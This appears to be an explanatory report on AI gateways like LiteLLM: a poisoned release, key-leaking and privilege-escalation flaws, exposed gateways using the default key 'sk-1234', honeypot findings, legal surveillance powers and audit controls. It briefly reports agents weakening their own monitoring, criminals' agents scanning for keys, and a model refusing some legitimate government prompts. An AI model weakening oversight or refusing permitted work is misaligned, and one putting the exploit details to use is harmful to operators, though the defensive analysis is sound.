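After the March attack, BerriAI rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images so customers could check that an image came from the company. On October 21, attackers got the new process to produce a malicious release.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an account from inside the company that makes LiteLLM, traces the attack to May, when someone put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. The key belonged to an internal tool the company used to run AI agents (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an unidentified attacker used the key to get into the company's systems and steal three access tokens for GitHub, the service that stores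 LiteLLM's source code. At least one of the tokens gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.

PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of LiteLLM's initial report, says the company believed the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of the company's own LiteLLM installation, which was reachable from the internet. The company had not yet confirmed how the attacker first got in. If this is correct, one gateway's logs gave the attacker the means to poison the gateway software for everyone else. It would also be a rare known case of an attacker exploiting a gateway's logs.

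*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the official release system built and signed the malicious version. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature shows who published a file, not whether someone else controlled the publisher's systems. The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the Docker images were available until 14:20. Companies that had escaped in March because they used the official image could be infected this time if they downloaded the latest one during those hours.

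The October malware was also better suited to attacking gateways. Like the March malware, it ran whenever Python started and collected cloud credentials and other secrets, but it took the provider keys stored in the gateway's database as well.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. There is good evidence that the attackers used what they stole. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, they were trying stolen AWS logins to see which AI models each account could reach. Wiz connected this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

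### A gateway that would send out its own keys

Attackers can exploit flaws in a gateway's ordinary software without poisoning a release. One flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-84377, let any logged-in user obtain the credentials that the gateway was supposed to keep from them.

A request to the gateway can include settings, such as the model provider's address, as well as a prompt. Normally the operator chooses this address, and the gateway attaches the organisation's provider key to each request it sends there. If an employee's request instead named a server that the employee controls, a vulnerable gateway would send the request there with the key attached, and the employee could copy the key.

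The AI gateway LiteLLM had a list of settings that users were not allowed to change. But the list was incomplete, and the gateway did not check for forbidden settings placed inside other fields, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Any logged-in user could therefore bypass their company's spending caps and logs. In a large company, that could mean thousands of people. It also includes anyone who has stolen a developer's gateway key.

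OSV's entry rates the flaw at 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity, because an attacker needs an account and the formula counts the loss of secrecy but no direct damage to data or service. That score seems too low for a gateway, where the secret may be a key to which the whole organisation's AI use is billed, though it might be about right for an ordinary web application. BerriAI released fixes in August, and Crosley notes that every final version published before August 9 was vulnerable. The entry is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

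Other flaws would have let an ordinary user take over the whole gateway. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes one in which the software did not check whether someone changing the configuration was an administrator, so a user could make the gateway run their own code. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three flaws with a similar result. Users creating a new key could specify which parts of the gateway it could access, and LiteLLM did not check whether their role allowed that access. A user could then become an administrator and run code on the server through a feature for customised safety checks.

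These flaws expose the gateway's traffic as well as its keys (The Hacker News, 2026). Obsidian reported the three flaws to BerriAI in February, and BerriAI had fixed them by early May. Again, researchers found the flaws, and neither account describes an attacker using them to read conversations.

### Gateways left open to the internet

In September 2026, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported on a Wiz scan of LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no key at all. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the count as 294 out of 3,074 and the default key as `sk-1234`, an example that the operators had never replaced.

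Anyone with the administrator key can use the provider accounts and change the gateway's settings. To find out whether an intruder could get further, Wiz had Claude Code search LiteLLM's source code for ways to run commands. The feature for customised safety checks allowed this, so an administrator could take full control of the machine and reach the credentials that connected it to the company's cloud account.

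The one-in-ten figure covers only gateways visible from the internet, and many companies keep theirs on an internal network. Some of the 294 may also have been decoys, because researchers, including those at Wiz, set up fake LiteLLM servers with the default key.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM and several other AI programs. A flaw made the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to tools accept any password, and attackers got in with the letter "x". They also used a page where operators can test a new tool before adding it, because LiteLLM ran whatever command the tester supplied. One such command installed a cryptocurrency miner, deleted the installation files and sent back a normal reply, so that the test appeared to have worked.

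Other attackers knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key was not in any file on the disk, so they retrieved it from the running program's memory. They also sent a request to decoys with the default key, telling the model to output only its name. Wiz thinks the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, run models at the owner's expense or move on to another target.

Besides the attempts recorded on decoys, there is some evidence of attacks on real systems. In June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw in the tool-testing page to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine this flaw with another so that the attackers don't need an account. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, describes attacks on exposed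 LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected credentials, secured continued access and mined cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE (2026) covers a case from the security company Darktrace in which someone used a working gateway connected to Amazon's model service to mine cryptocurrency.

Attackers who mine cryptocurrency could use any computer, so they gain nothing from a gateway's position between agents and models. Credential thieves gain more, because one gateway may hold keys for several providers. But investigators have not published evidence that an intruder read or altered users' traffic in any of the LiteLLM cases. The known cases of altered tool calls come from the study by Liu and colleagues, and the gateways' own operators were most likely responsible for those.

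That difference is partly due to what investigators can observe. Using a stolen key leaves evidence, such as an unexpected bill or an alert from AWS. An intruder can read traffic without leaving any evidence that a customer would see. Most decoys can't reveal this either, because they have no real users whose conversations an intruder could read. The decoys that Liu and colleagues ran were an exception, but they carried real users' traffic only after strangers had connected their own customers. In Athens, intruders copied phone calls for nearly seven months before a faulty update to their own software led to their discovery, so a year without reported interceptions is only modest reassurance.

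### AI agents that search for gateways

Exposed gateways attract malicious requests quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral put on the internet in late October, imitating LiteLLM and two programs for running models. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available or which version of the software was running. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Most visitors were apparently compiling lists of targets or checking what was there, although some of the addresses could have belonged to researchers doing surveys.

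AI agents now do some of the searching. Between October 3 and November 5, Amazon's MadPot decoy network captured requests from agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source system for testing computer security. Moses, who writes for Amazon's security blog, describes the activity as cybercrime campaigns. The agents were looking for exposed copies of LiteLLM and of Dify, a platform for building AI applications, to steal the API keys stored in them, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Because the evidence comes from decoys, it does not show how many real gateways the agents broke into, or whether they succeeded more often than ordinary scanning software. The agents that a company monitors can also be a threat. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its own agents had weakened the monitoring around them.

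The requests that Amazon captured included working memory from the criminals' agents, with details of their campaigns. An agent normally sends its working memory only to the model it runs on, so these agents may have been using Amazon's decoys as a free source of inference. That would have let Amazon read the criminals' plans.

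## Who controls a gateway and who can compel its operator

Amazon had full control of the decoys that the criminals' agents found. It owned the machines, wrote the software and decided what to record. Several parties divide these powers on most gateways, and governments may have authority over each party.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a bank runs the LiteLLM gateway on a server it rents from Amazon. Amazon owns the machine, so it can switch the gateway off and, unless special hardware prevents it, read what is in memory. BerriAI writes LiteLLM and can change how it handles requests by releasing a new version. The bank's administrators decide which models staff may use, what the gateway blocks, how long it keeps logs and who may read them. Courts and government agencies can order any of the three companies to hand over data, and sometimes forbid it to mention the order.

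One kind of control can lead to another. The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM release in October controlled only the software, but used it to take keys from machines they had never had access to. Legal power is less direct, because an agency usually needs the operator to act. The operator may therefore be able to object, and it can hand over only what it has or can collect.

### Five operators compared

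| Operator | What it usually controls | Who could change the rules unseen | Can the user leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner, such as an employer | Rules, and often the machine | Its own administrators | The company can, but its developers often cannot |
| A vendor that hosts gateways for customers | Software and a machine, often rented | The vendor's staff, by updating the software | Yes, by changing an address and replacing keys |
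| A reseller or aggregator | Rules and a rented machine | The reseller and every intermediary behind it | Yes, but there may be no affordable or permitted alternative |
| A cloud company | Machine and gateway software | The cloud company's staff | Yes, after moving accounts, data and security approvals |
| The model provider | Model, machine, software and rules | The provider's staff, who can also retrain the model | Only by switching to another model |

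Employees have the least choice. Their company can lock their machines to its gateway, and its administrators can start keeping full transcripts without telling anyone. But employees can at least find out who the administrators are, and employment law or a works council may limit what the company does. A programmer who runs a private gateway sets its rules and is the only person they apply to.

A customer of a hosted gateway usually sets some rules on a web page, such as spending caps, but cannot check that the vendor's servers follow them. Open-source software helps because the customer can read the code and run it without the vendor. Resellers are the hardest to check. They are also the easiest to leave, but a customer who leaves can't take back the prompts the reseller has already read.

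Cloud companies rent machines to gateway operators, and they also sell access to models through their own services. Selling access this way can take control away from the model provider. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security agencies, which the Pentagon uses through Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it is undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is using it. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

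Few customers could negotiate that. Most people who buy directly from a provider depend on it for everything, and they may still depend on it when they buy from someone else. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models at a few days' notice, and Windsurf's customers had no part in the decision.

A chain of intermediaries can also expose traffic to more governments. Many of the resellers in the test of 428 gateways sold through Chinese marketplaces, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The next company in the chain may be American, so a developer who knows only the first address in the chain cannot tell which countries' authorities could demand the traffic.

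### What American investigators can demand

Under the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, a judge can let investigators intercept messages as they travel. They must show probable cause that someone is committing a crime the Act covers, and must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can renew it. Since 1986 the Act has covered electronic communications, which it defines as almost any transfer of writing or data by wire, so an agent's request to a model would probably qualify. The judge can require technical help from a communications provider, a landlord or any "other person", which seems broad enough to include a gateway's operator.

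The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered the limits of that duty in 2003. The FBI had obtained orders requiring the operator of an in-car emergency-assistance system to let agents listen to conversations inside a vehicle. The court agreed that the company was an "other person" under the Act, but ruled against the FBI because the listening disabled the driver's emergency service and the Act requires interference to be kept to a minimum. A gateway can copy a request without delaying it, so its operator could not easily raise that objection.

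A wiretap order authorises investigators only to acquire communications, so an order to alter an agent's tool calls would need some other legal basis. In 2016 a judge used the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789, to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the order was valid.

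Stored records are easier to obtain, and a gateway may hold months of them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers communications and data that providers keep for their customers. In practice, investigators get a warrant for content, but for many other records, such as who holds an account, they need only a subpoena or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand.

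It therefore matters who runs the gateway. If the bank runs it, investigators who want the logs normally have to go to the bank, which can contest the demand. If a vendor runs it, the vendor may have to hand over the logs in secret. In 2017 the Justice Department issued guidance telling prosecutors to go to the business itself where that is practical and would not harm the investigation, but this is only guidance. Even if the bank runs the gateway, its protection is limited, because the model provider also receives every prompt and may keep it.

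Investigators have already used their power to demand stored records against AI companies. In October 2025 Forbes described the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which Homeland Security investigators obtained in a child-abuse case. Private lawsuits can affect more people than police warrants. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and others, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order, which lasted until late September, also covered many requests from programmers' software and applied to a very large number of people who were not suspected of anything.

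No live wiretap on an AI company's traffic is publicly known. Courts seal these orders, but investigators normally have to notify the target within 90 days after the tap ends, so if such taps were common, some would probably have come to light. Investigators may not need live taps when the provider stores the conversations.

### Section 702 and the wider definition of a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies compel companies to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the programme's rules once a year but does not approve each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the programme affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. The agencies also collect, without a warrant, messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners.

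Which companies must help depends on the definition of an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the definition covered telephone carriers, email and cloud services, and any other communication service provider with access to the communications themselves. In a secret case, the surveillance court ruled that one company did not qualify. The New York Times later reported that the company was a data centre. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so. It made exceptions for places such as hotels, homes, libraries and restaurants.

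A commercial gateway probably met the old definition, because its operator reads communications as it relays them. The new definition removes most of the doubt and covers even a company that only houses the gateway's server. An employer that runs a gateway only for its own staff is a harder case, because it may not be a "service provider". The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the kind of company in the secret case, but Congress did not write that promise into the definition.

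The law expired in June 2026, but collection continues. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until March 17, 2027. McDaniel explains that companies must still hand over material until then. Some may go to court, but advocates on all sides of the debate expect them to lose.

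In November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics, who have long wanted a warrant requirement, opposed a renewal without major reforms.

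It is not publicly known whether any agency has used section 702 to obtain AI prompts. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Google and Microsoft among the companies supplying data under the programme, and both now run AI services. Companies may publish the number of national-security demands they receive only in broad ranges, without saying which product each demand concerned. The lack of public cases is therefore much weaker evidence of non-use here than it is for wiretaps.

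### The British order to Apple

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister order a company to build or keep the ability to assist with surveillance. The order, called a technical capability notice, needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, and the company must not disclose it. Investigators still need a separate warrant to read messages, but the notice ensures that the company is able to comply with one.

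In January 2025, according to The Washington Post, the British government secretly ordered Apple to make its customers' most strongly encrypted backups accessible. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple could not read these backups, because only the customers' devices held the keys. It did not confirm the order or build the access. In February it stopped offering that type of encryption in Britain, and it challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

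Apple had designed a service that it could not read, so the government had to ask it to weaken the encryption, and Apple refused. A gateway normally handles everything as plain text, so the government wouldn't need to make that request of its operator. A notice could require the operator to keep a copy of chosen users' traffic ready for delivery. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator is wide and probably covers commercial gateways with British customers.

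British law may also compel a gateway's operator to do more than copy traffic. Telecommunications operators must help carry out warrants for "equipment interference", which means hacking to obtain information. On its face, such a warrant might require the operator to add a tool call that makes an agent copy a file. There is no public example of this, and a court might well find it disproportionate.

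Neither the United States nor Britain has a law written to require an intercept function in AI services. CALEA exempts information services, and although the US regulator has interpreted it to cover broadband, a model that generates its own answers is much less like a telephone call than broadband is. British ministers don't need a new law, because they can order individual companies to build an intercept capability. They may already have given such an order to an AI company, which would not be allowed to disclose it.

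### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of these laws help a government obtain data from an operator. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the government wanted to stop an operator from restricting the government's actions.

The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions except these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop them as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, barring it from military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic endangered national security, while the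 second implied the company was essential to it.

Hegseth carried out the first threat in March under two laws, and the two lawsuits that followed had opposite results. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon had warned in its risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no such access, which the government did not rebut, and told the appeals court the same in a 96-page filing (Newsday, 2026). The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views.

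In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The opinion cites restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he had similarly said that the model was unpredictable even if Anthropic had no kill switch (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

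The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply different laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully, which requires no bad motive. It looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

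CCIA, a technology lobby group that supported Anthropic in court, has an interest in a narrow reading, but its worry seems justified. Under the majority's definition, a company selling a gateway that blocks certain requests could presumably also be a supply-chain risk, even if its contract stated every rule.

The two courts were partly describing different kinds of control. Lin shows convincingly that Anthropic had no control over the machine. But Anthropic trains the model, and it can make the next version more reluctant to do certain work, which testing may or may not catch. The majority was right to treat training as a form of control, but every model provider has that control, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one. The court did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, only that the fear of sabotage was reasonable, and it gave the Pentagon considerable deference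 in deciding so. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

An early dispute shows how easily people can mistake the source of a restriction. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The government cited the episode in court as evidence against the company, but nothing in Lin's record suggests the agency thought anyone had acted maliciously.

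### Gatekeeping and the Warner draft

Companies also use control over access against each other. A shopping agent needs access to a shop's website, and the shop can refuse it. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) complains that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search tool, from using Slack data. He argues that people need agents to push back against platforms whose software already works against them, for instance by adjusting prices to each customer. Boulos works for Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in open access.

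Platforms also have a case for excluding some agents. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, it alleged that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Shops have to deal with fraud and mistaken orders, and both are harder to trace when an agent hides what it is. But a platform can give the same reason for excluding a competitor's agent as for excluding a dangerous one.

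In June 2026 Warner released a discussion draft that would take some of this choice away from platforms. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface through which users' chosen agents could act for them. Outside agents would get access equivalent to that of the platform's own agents. The platform could still set reasonable privacy and security standards, but it would have to publish them and give reasons when it refused an agent. Changing the interface to shut out an authorised agent would be a violation. The platform would still own the machine and write the software, but it would lose some of its power over the rules, including the power to change them quietly.

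Agents would also have duties to act in the user's interest, keep real-time records that the user can see, and avoid using personal data for advertising. They could not transfer their authority without the user's express permission. It is unclear whether sending a user's requests through a third party's gateway would count as a transfer.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, finds encouraging precedents in telephone regulation. In 1968 the US telecoms regulator ruled that telephone monopolies must let customers attach their own devices to the network, and a 1996 law let people keep their number when they changed carrier. Both made it easier to compete with incumbents. Goodman is less sure about enforcement. European rules that require large platforms to open up have proved hard to apply to Apple and Meta. Nobody can yet produce a reliable record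 of why an agent did something, and it may be hard to tell whether an agent has misjudged what a shopper wants or is serving the seller.

The draft would also require every agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission before acting for a user, and the commission could remove an agent for violations. Removal would presumably shut the agent out of every large platform at once, which no single platform can do today. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies, and thinks the registration requirement may rely on the commission being more independent than it now is. Chan and colleagues had a similar worry about certifying agents centrally. All this is hypothetical for now, since Warner had not formally introduced the bill when he published the draft.

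### How a control point acquires new uses

A company might install a gateway to limit spending. Because the gateway already reads every request, the security staff use it to look for leaked passwords. A manager then wants to know which developers use agents least. When a former employee sues, the lawyers ask for the logs, and a prosecutor may later obtain a warrant for the same files. Installing the gateway took money and effort, but each later use takes little of either. Each use may look reasonable on its own, so nobody has to decide whether the company would have built the gateway for all of them.

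USAi, the General Services Administration's platform for letting federal agencies try AI models from several companies, also made it easy to remove one company's models for a political reason. On February 27, 2026, within hours of President Trump telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the GSA announced that it would immediately suspend all of the company's models on the platform. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described both measures in an order six months later, which found that the president's instruction was part of an unlawful retaliation.

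Governments can sometimes put a gateway to new uses without compelling its operator. Boulos gives the example of police who avoided warrant requirements by buying passengers' flight data from airlines, until public scrutiny ended the programme. The Justice Department has also asked Apple to remove apps it disliked from the App Store. In both cases, a private company had built a control point for business reasons and was willing to cooperate, so the government did not need its own. American law restricts what communications providers may voluntarily give the government, but it leaves gaps for data brokers. In 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, according to *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony to Congress for the digital-rights group EFF.

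Guariglia adds that people's privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to follow one person. AI can combine scattered records into a detailed portrait of someone's religion, health or politics, and it can do the same with gateway logs. Having agents read every transcript closely is still expensive, as the investigators at OpenAI found, but searching a company's logs for everyone who mentioned a union or a medical condition would cost far less.

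Someone else can also get hold of a facility and use it for a new purpose. Guariglia's example is EternalBlue, a method of exploiting a software flaw. The NSA kept it secret for its own spying, but hostile states and criminals later used it. The agency didn't intend that, though it had chosen to leave the flaw unfixed.

New uses of data are easiest to prevent before the data is stored. The 2025 order that required OpenAI to keep deleted conversations did not apply to business customers who had already arranged for it to store nothing.

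## Access rules and audit records

Storing no transcripts removes the risk of leaking them but leaves a company without records to search when an agent misbehaves. A company that keeps records, or whose gateway can block and change requests, needs a way to prevent the gateway's administrators from misusing their access, or at least to detect it when they do.

### Comparing what ran with what someone approved

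The basic check is reconciliation, which means comparing two lists that ought to agree. Let T be the set of interceptions that are active, and W the set that someone with authority has approved. An auditor looks for

T \ W

which is everything in T that is not in W. Each item in it is unauthorised. Suppose a carrier is tapping phones 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the courts have approved taps on 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then someone is tapping phone 5 without authority, and nobody is tapping phone 4 although a court said they could. An auditor who only counted would find four taps and four approvals, and would notice nothing.

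The check fails if W, the list of approved taps, is missing, as it was in Athens, where Vodafone had never bought the system that would have held it. It also fails if one person can edit both lists, because someone who starts an illegal tap can then add a matching approval. Surveillance under section 702 has a related weakness. No court approves individual targets, so any list of approved targets has to come from the agencies themselves.

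Reconciliation is harder for a gateway because most approvals are rules that cover many events. Suppose a bank requires an approval for anything its gateway does to staff traffic beyond forwarding it. In March it has three:

- A1 allows the gateway to block any request that contains a customer's account number.
- A2 allows it to reroute the marketing team's requests to a cheaper model.
- A3 allows an investigator to read developer 17's transcripts from March 3 to March 10.

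The gateway's log for the month has five entries.

| Date | Action | Whose traffic | Matching approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Read | Developer 17 | A3 | Authorised |
| March 5 | Block (account number found) | A branch office | A1 | Authorised |
| March 9 | Reroute | Marketing | A2 | Authorised |
| March 12 | Read | Developer 17 | None, since A3 ended on March 10 | Unauthorised |
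| March 12 | Rewrite | Developer 22 | None | Unauthorised |

The last two entries make up T \ W. Someone has to ask about both, but neither proves bad intent. The investigator may have lost track of the date, and the rewrite may have removed a password from a prompt.

The result also depends on how narrow the approvals are. If the bank had approved "security monitoring of all staff" for the year, the late read would have passed. And the bank has to decide what counts as a read. The gateway's software reads every request to forward it, so logging all of these reads would make the few that matter hard to find. It makes more sense to log a read only when a person, or a program that isn't needed for forwarding, opens the content.

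### Two approvers and separate roles

Dual approval requires two people to agree to an action before anyone carries it out. Separation of roles prevents the person who requests an action from carrying it out. At the bank, an investigator might ask to read a transcript, and the head of security and the data-protection officer might both approve. An administrator who cannot approve requests would then retrieve the file. None of the four should be able to edit the log.

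In American telephone law, CALEA requires both a lawful order and the action of a carrier's employee before an interception can begin. The Federal Communications Commission rule *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021) adds that a carrier must make a senior officer responsible for the process and that its staff need the carrier's own authorisation as well as the legal one.

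Such rules only work if the person who carries out the request can tell a real approval from a fake. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 for spying on a love interest and had kept the scheme running for about a year by forging judges' signatures. The roles were separate on paper, but the forged orders came from the person who wanted the wiretaps. A company can prevent this kind of forgery by having each approver sign with a key held on their own device, so the administrator can check the signature without relying on the requester.

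People can't approve each of a million requests a day. For automatic actions, the bank would have to require dual approval for the rules and the gateway's software, then let the gateway apply approved rules by itself. Dual approval might have slowed the attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM release in October. But at least one of the tokens they stole gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories, and someone with that much control can often switch off the rule that requires a second person's approval.

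An administrator should not have to wait for two managers' approval in an emergency, such as an agent sending out customer data at three in the morning. Companies usually let one person act immediately and seek approval the next day. This exception is sensible as long as the log records every use and someone investigates if emergencies start to happen weekly.

### Credentials that expire and keys held elsewhere

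A credential that expires soon is less useful to a thief. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a master key that had been exposed in May and still worked five months later. If the key had expired after a day, the attacker could not have used it. But the people behind the October release were trying stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours, so a one-day credential would often still have worked for them, while a one-hour credential usually would not. Short lifetimes don't help against an intruder who stays inside the gateway, because the gateway keeps receiving fresh credentials.

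The provider's keys are the most valuable credentials a gateway holds. A company could move them to a separate, much simpler service that would receive each request from the gateway, attach the key, and forward the request only to addresses on a fixed list. This would have blocked exploitation of the LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user have the company's key sent to a server of their choice, because that server would not have been on the list.

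An intruder who controlled the gateway could still spend the company's money by sending requests through the key service. But they couldn't steal the keys, so they would lose access once the company removed them from the gateway. The key service also handles each request as plain text, however, so it is a second interception chokepoint. It is a smaller program with fewer features to attack, but the company would have to decide whether that justifies having another machine to secure.

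### How long to keep the records

Retention limits reduce what an intruder can steal. If a company keeps transcripts for R days and an intruder has access for d days, the intruder can read R + d days of traffic. A week's access exposes 372 days of traffic if the company keeps transcripts for a year, but 37 days if it keeps them for 30 days.

Deleting all records quickly would be a mistake. Vodafone kept its exchanges' transaction logs for only five days, so investigators lost what might have been the best evidence of who installed the rogue software. Those logs recorded what people did to the switches and contained no conversations. A company can delete transcripts after weeks and still keep the record of its administrators' actions for years.

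American rules require a carrier to keep its records of interceptions for a "reasonable period of time as determined by the carrier", according to FindLaw's *Maintaining secure and accurate records*. That might allow a period as short as Vodafone's five days, which the company presumably considered reasonable.

### A log that its author cannot rewrite

If administrators can edit the record of their own actions, keeping it for years achieves little. An append-only log prevents this by linking each entry to the one before it. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the input, from the new entry and the previous hash:

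hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of everything before it, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later hash change.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who holds the whole log from altering an entry and recomputing every hash after it. A separate party therefore has to hold a copy of the log, or at least receive the latest hash every few minutes. The recomputed chain then won't match a hash that the administrator can no longer change.

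Liu and colleagues, who tested the 428 gateways, also tried an append-only log as a defence. Their version belongs to the gateway's customer. Each entry records the request, the response, the gateway's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the raw response, and takes up about 1.26 KB, according to Crosley. For a company that makes a million calls a day, this comes to

1,000,000 × 1.26 KB ≈ 1.26 GB a day

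or about 460 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Real agents would probably need much more space if the log stored everything they sent. Liu and colleagues measured the 1.26 KB in a controlled test with synthetic data. Their decoy gateways, which carried real coding sessions, handled about 13 GB of text for roughly two billion tokens, or 6.5 bytes per token. An agent well into a programming task might send 50,000 tokens in one request, because each request repeats the conversation so far. That is 325 KB, so a day with a million such requests would add 325 GB to the log.

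If the log stores a hash of each request instead of its text, the entries stay small and anyone who steals the log gets no passwords. The software should mix a secret random value into each hash, because otherwise a thief could guess short messages and check the guesses. While the company still has the transcript, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. Once the transcript is gone, the hash shows only that some request existed.

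A log prevents nothing by itself, as Crosley notes. If a gateway alters a command, the agent may run it within seconds, while an auditor may not read the entry until the following week. An append-only log also does not guarantee an honest record. An operator who copies a password and makes no entry leaves a consistent chain. Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology alone can ensure that log entries correspond to real events. The log that Liu and colleagues tested does not rely on the operator's honesty, because the customer writes it, but it can only record what the agent sent and received, not what happened inside the gateway.

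### What telephone carriers have to record

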